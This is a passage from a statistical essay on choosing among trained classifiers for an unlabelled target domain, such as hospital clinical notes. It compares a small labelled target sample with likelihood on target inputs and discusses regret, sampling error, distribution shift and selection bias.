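# Choosing a Model for an Unlabelled Target Domain: Small Labelled Samples or Likelihood on Target Inputs

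## The selection problem and the two criteria

Model selection in machine learning is the choice of one model from several trained candidates. The usual method is to score every candidate on held-out labelled data and keep the best. This method fails when the model will be used on a kind of data with very few labels or none.

Suppose a hospital wants to find the clinical notes that report an accidental injury. It has a dozen text classifiers, all trained on newspaper articles because labelled articles were plentiful. It also has 20,000 unlabelled notes and enough money for a physician to label 50. The hospital can buy the 50 labels and keep the classifier that gets the most notes right. Or it can keep the classifier that gives the 20,000 notes the highest probability, which requires no labels, hoping that a model that predicts clinical prose well will also classify it well.

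*Parsing clinical text* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case of this kind, comparing three parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The Stanford, Charniak and Bikel parsers had all been trained on hand-analysed Wall Street Journal text. On 1,025 sentences from hospital progress notes, they scored 70.3, 68.4 and 66.6 respectively on an F-measure that runs to 100. Earlier work on general English had reported 86.3 for the Stanford parser and 91.0 for Charniak's, so the order of these two on newspaper text did not hold on the notes. This result calls for some caution because annotators produced the reference analyses of the notes by correcting the Stanford parser's output. But the Stanford parser also came first, narrowly, on 10,661 sentences from the Mayo Clinic.

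Clinical labels are scarce because physicians' time is expensive, as Jiang and colleagues note, and because another hospital's annotated notes are hard to obtain. *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language* describes the ethics approvals and data use agreements involved. Candidate models, however, are abundant. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) counted more than 1.9 million pre-trained models available for download on Hugging Face, the largest public repository.

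### Candidate pool, oracle and regret

We write $x$ for an input (a note) and $y$ for its label. The source domain is the distribution $p_S(x,y)$ that the labelled training data came from, here newspaper articles. The target domain is the distribution $p_T(x,y)$ of cases the chosen model will be used on, here the hospital's notes.

The candidate pool is a fixed set of $K$ trained models, $h_1,\dots,h_K$, which may share the same design. In *Annealing Structural Bias in Multilingual Weighted Grammar Induction*, Smith and Eisner (2006) chose among 18 versions of one grammar model for each language, combining three starting points with six settings of a smoothing parameter. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) trained each algorithm under ten settings and saved 20 checkpoints (copies of the model at successive stages of training) per run, giving 200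 candidates per algorithm.

The quantity that matters is accuracy on the target domain,

$$A_k = P_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[h_k(x)=y\big].$$

Oracle selection means choosing with full knowledge of these accuracies: $k^* = \arg\max_k A_k$. The regret of any other choice $\hat{k}$ is what it gives up against the oracle,

$$\text{regret}(\hat{k}) = A_{k^*} - A_{\hat{k}}.$$

Kay and colleagues define regret the same way, but with losses in place of accuracies, and point out that computing it requires a fully labelled benchmark.

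The three parsers, compared by F-measure instead of accuracy, show how much regret depends on the pool. Choosing the worst parser for the progress notes gives a regret of 3.7 points, while choosing the worst for the Mayo Clinic sentences gives a regret of 0.8. Regret does not measure how good the pool is. If all dozen candidates are poor on clinical notes, choosing the best one gives zero regret, but the hospital still has a poor classifier.

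The oracle is an upper limit for every criterion, but no one can use it in practice. Ericsson and colleagues report that many papers on domain adaptation (adjusting a model to a new domain using unlabelled data from that domain) tuned their methods on the labels of the target test set. The scores published in those papers are therefore oracle scores, and a user without those labels should expect lower ones.

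### The two criteria

Supervised selection takes $n$ labelled cases from the target domain and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on them:

$$\hat{k}_{\text{sup}} = \arg\max_{k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h_k(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. In the hospital's case $n=50$.

Likelihood selection takes $m$ unlabelled target inputs and keeps the candidate that gives them the highest average log-probability:

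$$\hat{k}_{\text{lik}} = \arg\max_{k}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_k(x_j).$$

Here $m=20{,}000$, and no $y$ appears anywhere in the formula.

Smith and Eisner compare the two criteria, which they call "supervised" and "unsupervised" model selection, with the worst candidate and the oracle as lower and upper limits. The thesis that grew out of the same work, *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure* (Smith, 2006), uses "unsupervised" slightly more broadly. It scores each candidate on unannotated text by the objective used to train it, which is likelihood selection only if that objective was likelihood.

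### What the input likelihood is, and which models have one

A joint distribution over inputs and labels factors into two parts,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x), \qquad \log p(x,y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y\mid x).$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, is the input likelihood, the probability of the text regardless of its label. The second, $p(y\mid x)$, is the probability of a label given the text. Likelihood selection ranks candidates by the first factor, but a classifier's decision depends only on the second, since $p(x)$ is the same for every label it might assign to a given note. The later argument over likelihood depends on this distinction, because a model can improve on one factor without improving on the other.

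Not every model defines $p(x)$. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) separates text classifiers by the probability they represent. A discriminative classifier estimates $p(y\mid x)$ directly, while a generative one also models the text, usually as $p(x\mid y)$, and uses Bayes' rule to get a label. Naive Bayes, which treats the words of a document as independent given the class, is the oldest common example for text. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the modern forms in *Generative or Discriminative?*, and their definitions determine which candidates can be selected by likelihood.

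| Kind of model | What it computes | Input likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right language model | Each token given the tokens before it | Exact |
| Generative classifier with the label placed first | $p(x\mid y)$, one pass per label | Exact, after a sum over labels |
| Text diffusion model | A bound on the log-likelihood | Bound only |
| Masked language model | Each hidden token given the text around it | Pseudo-likelihood only |
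| Encoder with a classification head | $p(y\mid x)$ | None |

A token is a word or piece of a word. A left-to-right model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. A generative classifier computes the sum $p(x)=\sum_y p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, which is fast with two labels and slow with two thousand. A generative parser sums over all the trees that could underlie a sentence.

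The fourth and third rows of the table need more care. A masked model such as BERT predicts a hidden token from the rest of the sentence, on both sides, so the product of its token scores is not the probability of the sentence. A diffusion model gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which may be tighter for one candidate than for another. Comparing these bounds can therefore rank two diffusion models in the wrong order, even when their true likelihoods would have separated them.

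Most practitioners will meet the case in the last row. If the hospital's dozen candidates are encoders with a classification head, likelihood selection is not available, and the alternative to labels has to be some other label-free score. Generative classifiers can outperform encoders, though. Kasa and colleagues trained the main types of classifier from scratch on nine datasets. Among one-layer models, the encoder did best as training data grew, but at twelve layers, the left-to-right and diffusion classifiers beat it when training data were scarce.

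### Perplexity

Work on language models mostly reports likelihood as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\text{PPL}_k = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_k(x_j)\Big),$$

with $N$ the number of tokens in all $m$ texts together. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. One that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 30,000. As *The Word and the Way* (2026), a study of language models for German medical text, notes, the lowest perplexity and the highest probability of the test set are the same thing.

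That holds only while $N$ is the same for every candidate. Models with different tokenisers (the component that cuts text into tokens) can divide the same note into different numbers of tokens. For example, model A might cut a 1,000-byte note into 250 tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 2.2, and model B might cut it into 200 tokens with an average of 2.6. Model A has the lower perplexity, 9.0 against 13.5. But the total negative log-likelihood is 550 for A and 520 for B, so B gives the note the higher probability and should rank first under likelihood selection.

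To fix this, divide the total negative log-likelihood by a quantity that does not depend on the model. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token in nats, multiplied by the number of tokens and divided by the number of bytes times $\ln 2$. In the example, A has 0.79 bits per byte and B has 0.75, which restores the right order.

The word perplexity also has a second use, which is easy to confuse with the first. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study the perplexity of the correct output given the input. This is a function of $p(y\mid x)$, so computing it requires a label. It can favour the less accurate model because it depends on confidence as well as correctness. In their simplified two-class setting, where a model of accuracy $a$ makes every prediction with the same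 confidence $c$, the log-perplexity is $-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$, and lower is better. A model that is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 scores 0.93, while a model that is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.70 scores 0.61 and would be chosen. Their result is a reason for caution about scoring labelled answers by probability instead of accuracy. It does not bear directly on input likelihood, which is computed without the answer.

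### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between $p_S(x,y)$ and $p_T(x,y)$. The usual classification depends on which factor of the joint distribution changes and which stays fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes out the factorisations.

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. The shift from newspapers to clinical notes is largely of this kind. Clinical notes are terse, full of abbreviations and often ungrammatical, but a reader would usually give the same sentence the same label in either domain.

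Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. For example, *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* proposes a bedside monitoring system whose model is based on intensive-care records from Boston. In those records, patients deteriorate in about 4.4% of five-minute windows. Another hospital may have a quite different rate, even if deteriorating patients show the same signs in both.

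Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. If the second hospital treats patients earlier, a patient with the same readings is less likely to deteriorate there, and a model that learned the Boston relation will overestimate the risk at the second hospital.

Real shifts tend to combine covariate and concept shift. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) found both in the records of more than 40,000 patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital switched to a newer version of the international diagnosis codes. The switch coincided with a drop in the performance of models that predicted deaths in hospital.

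Usage of "covariate shift" also varies. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes to call any change in $p(x)$ a covariate shift, whether or not $p(y\mid x)$ holds. The stricter sense, which requires $p(y\mid x)$ to stay the same, is more useful for model selection because it includes the assumption that unlabelled inputs cannot confirm. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case in which the input distribution stays the same but every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs. Someone who sees only the inputs cannot distinguish this from no shift.

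Accuracy on labelled target cases reflects covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, whereas the candidates' likelihoods on the target inputs can reflect only the first two. Covariate shift changes $p(x)$, and label shift generally does too, because $p(x)$ is a mixture of the classes in their current proportions. A pure concept shift leaves $p(x)$ and those likelihoods unchanged, even if it makes the classifiers much less accurate.

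The drawback of spending the money on labels is noise. The 50 labelled notes measure target accuracy, which is the right quantity, but each note moves a candidate's score by two points, and chance alone can shift the score by several points. With 20,000 notes, the average log-likelihood hardly depends on which notes were sampled, so it ranks the candidates almost as unlimited notes would. But this ranking reflects how well the candidates predict clinical prose, and it helps the hospital only to the extent that candidates that predict the prose better also label it better.

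## Selecting on a small labelled sample from the target

To select on target labels, the hospital fixes its pool of a dozen classifiers, then draws 50 of the 20,000 notes uniformly at random. The 50 most recent notes, or 50 notes containing the word "fall", would come from a different distribution. A physician labels the notes without seeing any classifier's output, which avoids the weakness of the parser comparison, where annotators had started from one parser's analyses.

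Every classifier then labels the same 50 notes. The hospital makes a table with a row for each note and a column for each classifier, and enters 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. It keeps the classifier whose column has the highest average. Ties are common with so few notes, so the hospital should decide beforehand how to break them, for example by taking the classifier that is cheapest to run.

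### The error of a single score

Over repeated samples, a column average equals the classifier's true accuracy $A_k$ on average. Its standard error, the typical distance between the two, is

$$\text{SE}(\hat{A}_k)=\sqrt{\frac{A_k(1-A_k)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy and $n=50$ this is 5.7 points. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a classifier that gets 40 of the 50 notes right, it runs from 68.9% to 91.1%. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent cases approximately follow a normal distribution, and 50 cases may be too few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval in simulation, drawing true accuracies at random and generating 200 test sets of each size for each accuracy. With 100 questions,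 the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap (resampling the observed cases with replacement) were also too narrow. The failure is clearest when a classifier gets all 50 notes right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval,

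$$\frac{\hat{A}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{A}(1-\hat{A})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96,$$

which gives 67.0% to 88.8% for 40 correct notes out of 50, and 92.9% to 100% for a perfect score. The other is Bayesian. It starts from a uniform prior on the accuracy, and after $S$ correct labels the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. Both have much better coverage on small samples, but neither makes the sample more informative. The Wilson interval for 40 out of 50 is still 22 points wide.

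A small sample is even less informative when one class is rare. If 5% of the notes report an injury, 50 random notes contain two or three of them on average, and one sample in 13 contains none. A classifier that never reports an injury would have an accuracy of about 95%. The hospital would then want a measure such as recall, the share of true injuries that a classifier finds, but recall is measured only on the injury notes. Labelling more notes that are likely to report an injury would help, but that means choosing which notes to label instead of sampling them at random.

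The formulas also assume that the notes are independent. Notes about one patient share a diagnosis and often a writer, so a classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. This increases the variance of the accuracy estimate by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of notes per patient and $\rho$ is the share of the variance in correctness that lies between patients. If the 50 notes were five from each of 10 patients and $\rho$ were 0.3, the variance would be 2.2 times as large and the standard error would be 8.4 points, about the same as with 23 independent notes.

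Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how large the effect can be. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. Software tasks from the same code repository resembled one another much less than problems from the same template did. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Drawing notes at random from all 20,000 avoids the problem that would come from labelling everything in ten patients' files.

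### Comparing two candidates

Selection depends on the differences between candidate models' scores. When every candidate labels the same notes, the difference between two models' scores is less noisy than either score, because a hard note tends to lower both and the effect cancels.

Take two classifiers with disagreement rate $d$, the share of cases on which exactly one of them is correct. For each note, subtract the second classifier's entry in the table from the first's. The result is 1 or −1 on a share $d$ of the notes and 0 on the rest. Its mean is the accuracy gap $\Delta$ and its variance is $d-\Delta^2$, so

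$$\text{SE}(\hat{A}_a-\hat{A}_b)=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

With a disagreement rate of 10% and 50 notes, the standard error of the difference between the two classifiers' scores is about 4.5 points. Scoring them on separate samples of 50 notes would give $\sqrt{2}\times 5.7=8.0$ points.

When a task has only two labels, as the injury task does, and two classifiers disagree on a note, exactly one of them is right. The hospital can therefore compute $d$ over all 20,000 notes before paying for any labels. The classifiers' accuracies can differ by at most $d$, so there is little need to compare two that disagree on only 1% of the notes.

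In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference was close to the standard error of one model's score. At 80% accuracy this corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 16%, so the 10% rate above describes rather similar candidates. Part of the noise came from the models themselves, which can answer the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models at 50% accuracy had to differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired test, 8 points in a paired test, and 2 to 4 points in a paired test that also averaged several answers per problem. Averaging would not reduce the noise for a classifier that always gives the same note the same label.

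Under a normal approximation, the chance that the better of two candidates comes out ahead is

$$P(\text{right choice})\approx\Phi\!\left(\Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{d-\Delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For two classifiers 3 points apart with a disagreement rate of 10%, it is 75% at $n=50$ and 98% at $n=500$. Reaching 95% takes about 300 labels. The table gives the chance for other disagreement rates at the same 3-point gap, with a coin toss deciding ties.

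| Disagreement rate | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 91% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 75% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| 20% | 68% | 75% | 83% | 93% |

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of notes, a sample of 50 labelled notes will include about five that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, and only these affect the choice. By exact calculation, the better classifier scores higher on the sample 67% of the time, the worse one scores higher 18% of the time, and they tie 15% of the time.

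The hospital has a 25% chance of choosing the wrong model, but that model is only 3 points worse, so the expected regret is about 0.75 points. A larger gap would make a wrong choice more harmful but also easier to avoid, and a smaller gap would hardly matter. At this disagreement rate, a gap of 3 points is close to the worst for the hospital, and no gap gives an expected regret above about 0.8 points.

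The same arithmetic shows how much confidence a particular result deserves. Suppose classifier A gets 43 notes right and B gets 40. When only these totals are available, Bowyer and colleagues suggest treating the two scores as independent and drawing from their Beta posteriors, which gives a probability of about 78% that A is better. Now suppose the table shows that A alone was right on four notes and B alone on one. With a uniform prior on A's share of the notes that only one classifier gets right, the probability rises to 89%, which is a reason to keep the whole table. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly recommends reporting pairwise differences with their own standard errors, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

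### A guarantee for the whole pool

With a dozen candidates or a hundred, the hospital needs all the scores to be roughly right at once. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of each one. For an average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(|\hat{A}_k-A_k|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the $K$ scores is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

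$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If every model's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true accuracy, the oracle's choice scores at least $A_{k^*}-\varepsilon$. The selected model scores at least as high, and its true accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below its score, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$.

For $K=100$, $n=50$ and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 29 points and the regret guarantee is 58 points, which rules out almost nothing. The number of candidates is only a minor cause of this because it enters the bound through a logarithm. With the same 50 labels, $\varepsilon$ is 19 points for a single candidate and 25 for the hospital's dozen. The number of labels matters far more. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 3 points with 100 candidates takes about 18,400 labels.

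A better selection rule could not escape this entirely. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CARVE*, proved upper and lower bounds on the labels needed for a closely related decision. Their application is chip design, where an operator has a base model and $J$ saved specialists and wants to know whether a specialist can replace the base on a new circuit. The operator must avoid choosing a specialist that is worse than the base, and must choose some specialist whenever at least one improves on the base by $\gamma$ or more. Let $n^*$ be the smallest number of labelled cases that achieves both with probability $1-\delta$, for every possible set of specialists and every target distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ no greater than 1/4,

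$$\frac{\ln(J/\delta)}{64\gamma^2}\;\le\; n^*\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(2J/\delta)}{\gamma^2}\right\rceil.$$

The upper bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, as above, to paired differences. The rule accepts a specialist only if it beats the base by at least $\sqrt{2\ln(2J/\delta)/n}$ on the sample. For the lower bound, Zhang and colleagues considered several target distributions, each with a different specialist as the useful one, and another in which every specialist is harmful. No rule can reliably tell these distributions apart with too few cases.

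Suppose the hospital already uses one of its classifiers and has 11 alternatives. For $\gamma=0.03$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem puts $n^*$ between 94 and about 54,000. Both bounds grow with $1/\gamma^2$ and the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the gap between them leaves $n^*$ very uncertain. Even the lower bound is more than 50 notes. The acceptance rule from the proof is useless with 50 notes, because an alternative would have to beat the current classifier by 49 points.

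*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives a related lower bound, adapting an argument by Blum and Hardt. A leaderboard that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ for $k$ models fixed in advance needs at least $\ln k/(256\varepsilon^2)$ cases, or 20 for 100 models and an error of 3 points. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which the labels read must settle which of two candidates does better on a fixed set of cases, whatever the unread labels are. In the paper's model, which covers classifiers that may decline to answer, about half the labels would be enough if it were known which ones to read, but any procedure that has to find them must read almost all the labels.

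### Why the choice is usually better than its guarantee

These guarantees have to hold for the least favourable pool of candidates. Blum and Hardt's construction places one slightly better candidate among others whose errors are independent. Real candidates often share training data and designs, so their errors are correlated, and the union bound does not use this correlation. A sample of easy notes, for example, raises all their scores together and leaves their order mostly intact.

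Real candidates may also differ widely in accuracy. A classifier that is 20 points worse than the best, and disagrees with it on 30% of the notes, has about a 0.3% chance of scoring higher on a sample of 50 notes. In practice, a wrong choice is therefore likely to be a candidate near the top, which is only slightly less accurate than the best.

A model by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, turns this into numbers. Suppose the true accuracies in the pool follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation $e$, on top of any error that all candidates share. Let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal values, which is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 2.51 for 100. The oracle's choice then lies $s\kappa_K$ above the pool's average accuracy, and the winner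 on the sample lies

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

above it. Supervised selection therefore closes a share $s/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ of the gap between a random choice and the oracle.

A 10% disagreement rate and 50 labels give noise of $e\approx3.2$ points. If the true accuracies of 100 candidates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the oracle gains 6.3 points over a random choice, supervised selection gains 3.9, and the expected regret is 2.4 points. This is close to the worst case for that amount of noise, because a wrong choice loses less accuracy when the candidates' accuracies are closer together, and the candidates are easier to rank when their accuracies are further apart. For a dozen candidates, the expected regret is 1.5 points.

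Real pools may not be normally distributed, so these numbers are only a guide. Hu and Tang tested the normal model on instructions that language models had rewritten for themselves. They compared each winning rewrite's measured advantage over the others with its advantage on held-out questions. Across nine settings and samples of 8 to 256 questions, the predicted ratio of the two was off by 0.064 on average. The predictions were too optimistic where a few rewrites performed very badly.

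### The winner's inflated score

Even if each candidate's score is unbiased, the winner's score tends to be too high because it reflects good luck as well as accuracy. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. On 50 notes, the normal approximation puts the winner's expected score $2.51\times5.7\approx14$ points above its true accuracy, so the hospital would see a score of about 94%. An exact binomial calculation gives 13 points. If the errors are correlated and the disagreement rate is 10%, the inflation falls to about 8 points, or about 5 points with only a dozen candidates.

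Inflation in the winner's score is separate from regret. The candidates in this example are equally good, so the regret is zero however inflated that score is. The inflation does no harm if the hospital only has to choose a classifier, but it matters when someone uses the same score to decide whether the chosen classifier is good enough for patients.

Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points across 14 language-model benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 software tasks, two models shared first place at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

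Their correction is a bootstrap that anyone with the full table of results can run. Each draw samples rows with replacement, taking fewer than the table has (268 out of 500 in the setting used for SWE-bench), and ranks the candidates on those rows. The correction is the amount by which the winner's score on those rows exceeds its score on the full table, averaged over thousands of draws and multiplied by the square root of the fraction of rows drawn. Sampling whole rows preserves the correlation between candidates. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half, with 200 random splits per benchmark. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The supporting theorem is for large samples, so with 50 notes the adjustment would be rough.

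### Using the same sample again

The union bound assumes that the hospital fixed its pool of candidates before seeing any labels. Scoring more candidates chosen in advance on the same 50 notes loosens the bound only slightly, because $K$ enters only through its logarithm. The assumption fails if the hospital uses the scores to adjust its classifiers and then scores them again on the same notes, because the new candidates depend on the sample. Some of their apparent improvement then comes from fitting chance patterns in those notes.

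Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave the standard demonstration in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from a known distribution. They then tuned a classifier's settings on each set, step by step, to lower its cross-validation error, which is the average error when each part of the data is left out of training in turn. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps.

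They found the same pattern on 13 standard data sets. They compared a simple version of the classifier, with a single scale setting for all input features, to a more flexible version with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not have been worse. But its test error was significantly lower on only one of the 13 data sets. On a heart disease data set, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version, although its selection score was better. The additional settings had mostly made it easier to fit noise during tuning.

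Cawley and Talbot also tested the seemingly harmless habit of choosing settings once on all the data and then running cross-validation with those settings fixed. Compared with choosing the settings afresh inside each round, this gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, by up to 1.2 points. The gap was often about as large as the differences between competing algorithms. A larger validation set reduces the underlying problem. When they increased it from 64 to 256 cases on synthetic data, the chosen settings were closer to the true optimum and there were fewer bad choices.

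Systems that improve their own instructions now routinely reuse the same labelled sample. In each round of Hu and Tang's experiments, a language model proposed four rewrites of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. In a pre-registered study, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably improve the final result. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

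### Early experiments with realistic sample sizes

Researchers studying how to learn from few labels were slow to account for these errors. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) examines semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. Studies on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, commonly trained on 1,000 labels and tuned their settings on a validation set of about 7,000, although anyone with 8,000 labels would have trained on most of them.

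Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that estimating a single model's error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 validation cases. They then scored models trained with five semi-supervised methods, whose test errors ranged from 5.4% to 7.6%, on ten separate random validation sets of each size tested. With 1,000 cases, they could distinguish some of the methods. With 100 cases, a tenth of the training set, scores varied more between validation sets than between methods. This remained true when they used paired differences from one reference method to account for correlation between the methods' scores.

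The result fits the formula for a single score, since an error rate of 6% measured on 100 cases has a standard error of 2.4 points. But Oliver and colleagues asked whether the methods could be ranked reliably, which is harder than choosing one with low regret. All five were within 2.3 points of one another, so even the worst choice would have raised the error rate by no more than that.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) directly measured how good the choice is when the candidates are prompts, meaning different wordings of the same request to a language model. They used 41 tasks that ask for facts, such as a person's birthplace, with up to 16 prompts per task and nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They used the same five labelled examples as demonstrations in the prompt and as the data for choosing it.

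They compared two selection criteria, averaging each over all 120 orders of the five examples. Cross-validation scored each example with the other four as demonstrations. Minimum description length scored each example with only the preceding ones as demonstrations, on the principle that a better method compresses the labels more.

Both criteria did only slightly better than a random choice. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt and closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time and had a 27% chance of choosing one about 13 points less accurate than the average.

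In a second experiment, Perez and colleagues used 32 examples to choose among 16 training configurations for ADAPET, at the time a leading method for learning from few examples. Over eight language tasks, the best configurations averaged 77.2 and the average configuration 73.9. Those chosen by minimum description length averaged 73.4 and those chosen by cross-validation 73.0, so both methods did slightly worse than a random choice would on average.

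Sampling noise from using only five examples explains part of this. But it does not easily explain why, in tests on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, increasing the number of examples to 40 did not clearly improve prompt selection. The score used to rank the prompts may be one reason. Perez and colleagues used the probability the model gave to the correct answer, because accuracy on five examples produces too many ties. Veličković and colleagues later showed that this kind of score can favour the less accurate model.

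The hospital's task is also easier because its classifiers are already trained, so all 50 labels can be used to compare them. In the ADAPET experiment, a new model had to be trained for each configuration on some of the 32 examples and scored on the rest, and random variation between training runs made the scores noisier.

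## Selecting on labels from a different distribution

The hospital may already have some labelled text. The newspaper archive behind its training data might include 5,000 labelled articles that none of the classifiers has seen. Keeping the classifier that scores best on labelled cases from the source domain, such as these articles, is called source validation. With 5,000 cases the scores contain little noise, but they measure accuracy on newspaper articles rather than on the hospital's notes. A researcher may also have labelled notes ten years ago, or one ward may code injuries for insurers. Selecting on those labels raises the same problem, because old notes and notes from a single ward can also differ from the notes the hospital wants to classify.

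### How a shift reverses a ranking

Suppose texts are of two kinds, full sentences and terse fragments. Fragments make up 10% of the newspaper articles and 80% of the clinical notes. Two classifiers have these accuracies:

| Classifier | Full sentences | Fragments | Newspaper articles | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 89.0% | 82.0% |

This is a covariate shift, because only the mix of texts changes. Model A leads model B by 3.5 points on the articles and trails it by 7 on the notes, so B is better overall once notes make up more than a third of the texts. If B were better on both kinds of text, no change in the mix could put A ahead.

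Under label shift, the two subgroups are the classes. For example, model A might find 60% of the texts that report an injury and label 98% of the others correctly, while model B finds 90% and labels 94% of the others correctly. A is more accurate when 5% of texts report an injury (96.1% against 93.8%), but B is more accurate when 30% do (92.8% against 86.6%).

Concept shift can reverse the ranking of two models even if the texts stay the same. Suppose A and B disagree only on the 10% of texts that mention an old injury, which A counts as an injury and B does not. If the newspaper annotators counted old injuries and the hospital does not, A scores 10 points higher than B on the newspaper labels but 10 points lower on the hospital's.

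As with sampling noise, a loss of accuracy that all candidates share leaves their order intact.

### When 50 target labels are worth more than 5,000 source labels

Let $\Delta$ be the accuracy gap between two candidates on the target domain, and $\Delta+b$ their gap on the source domain, so that $b$ is the bias from the shift. Let $v$ be the variance of the paired difference on a single case, and assume it is the same in both domains. With $n_T$ target labels, the measured gap has a mean squared error of $v/n_T$. With $n_S$ source labels it is $b^2+v/n_S$. The target sample is the more accurate when

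$$|b|>\sqrt{v\left(\frac{1}{n_T}-\frac{1}{n_S}\right)}.$$

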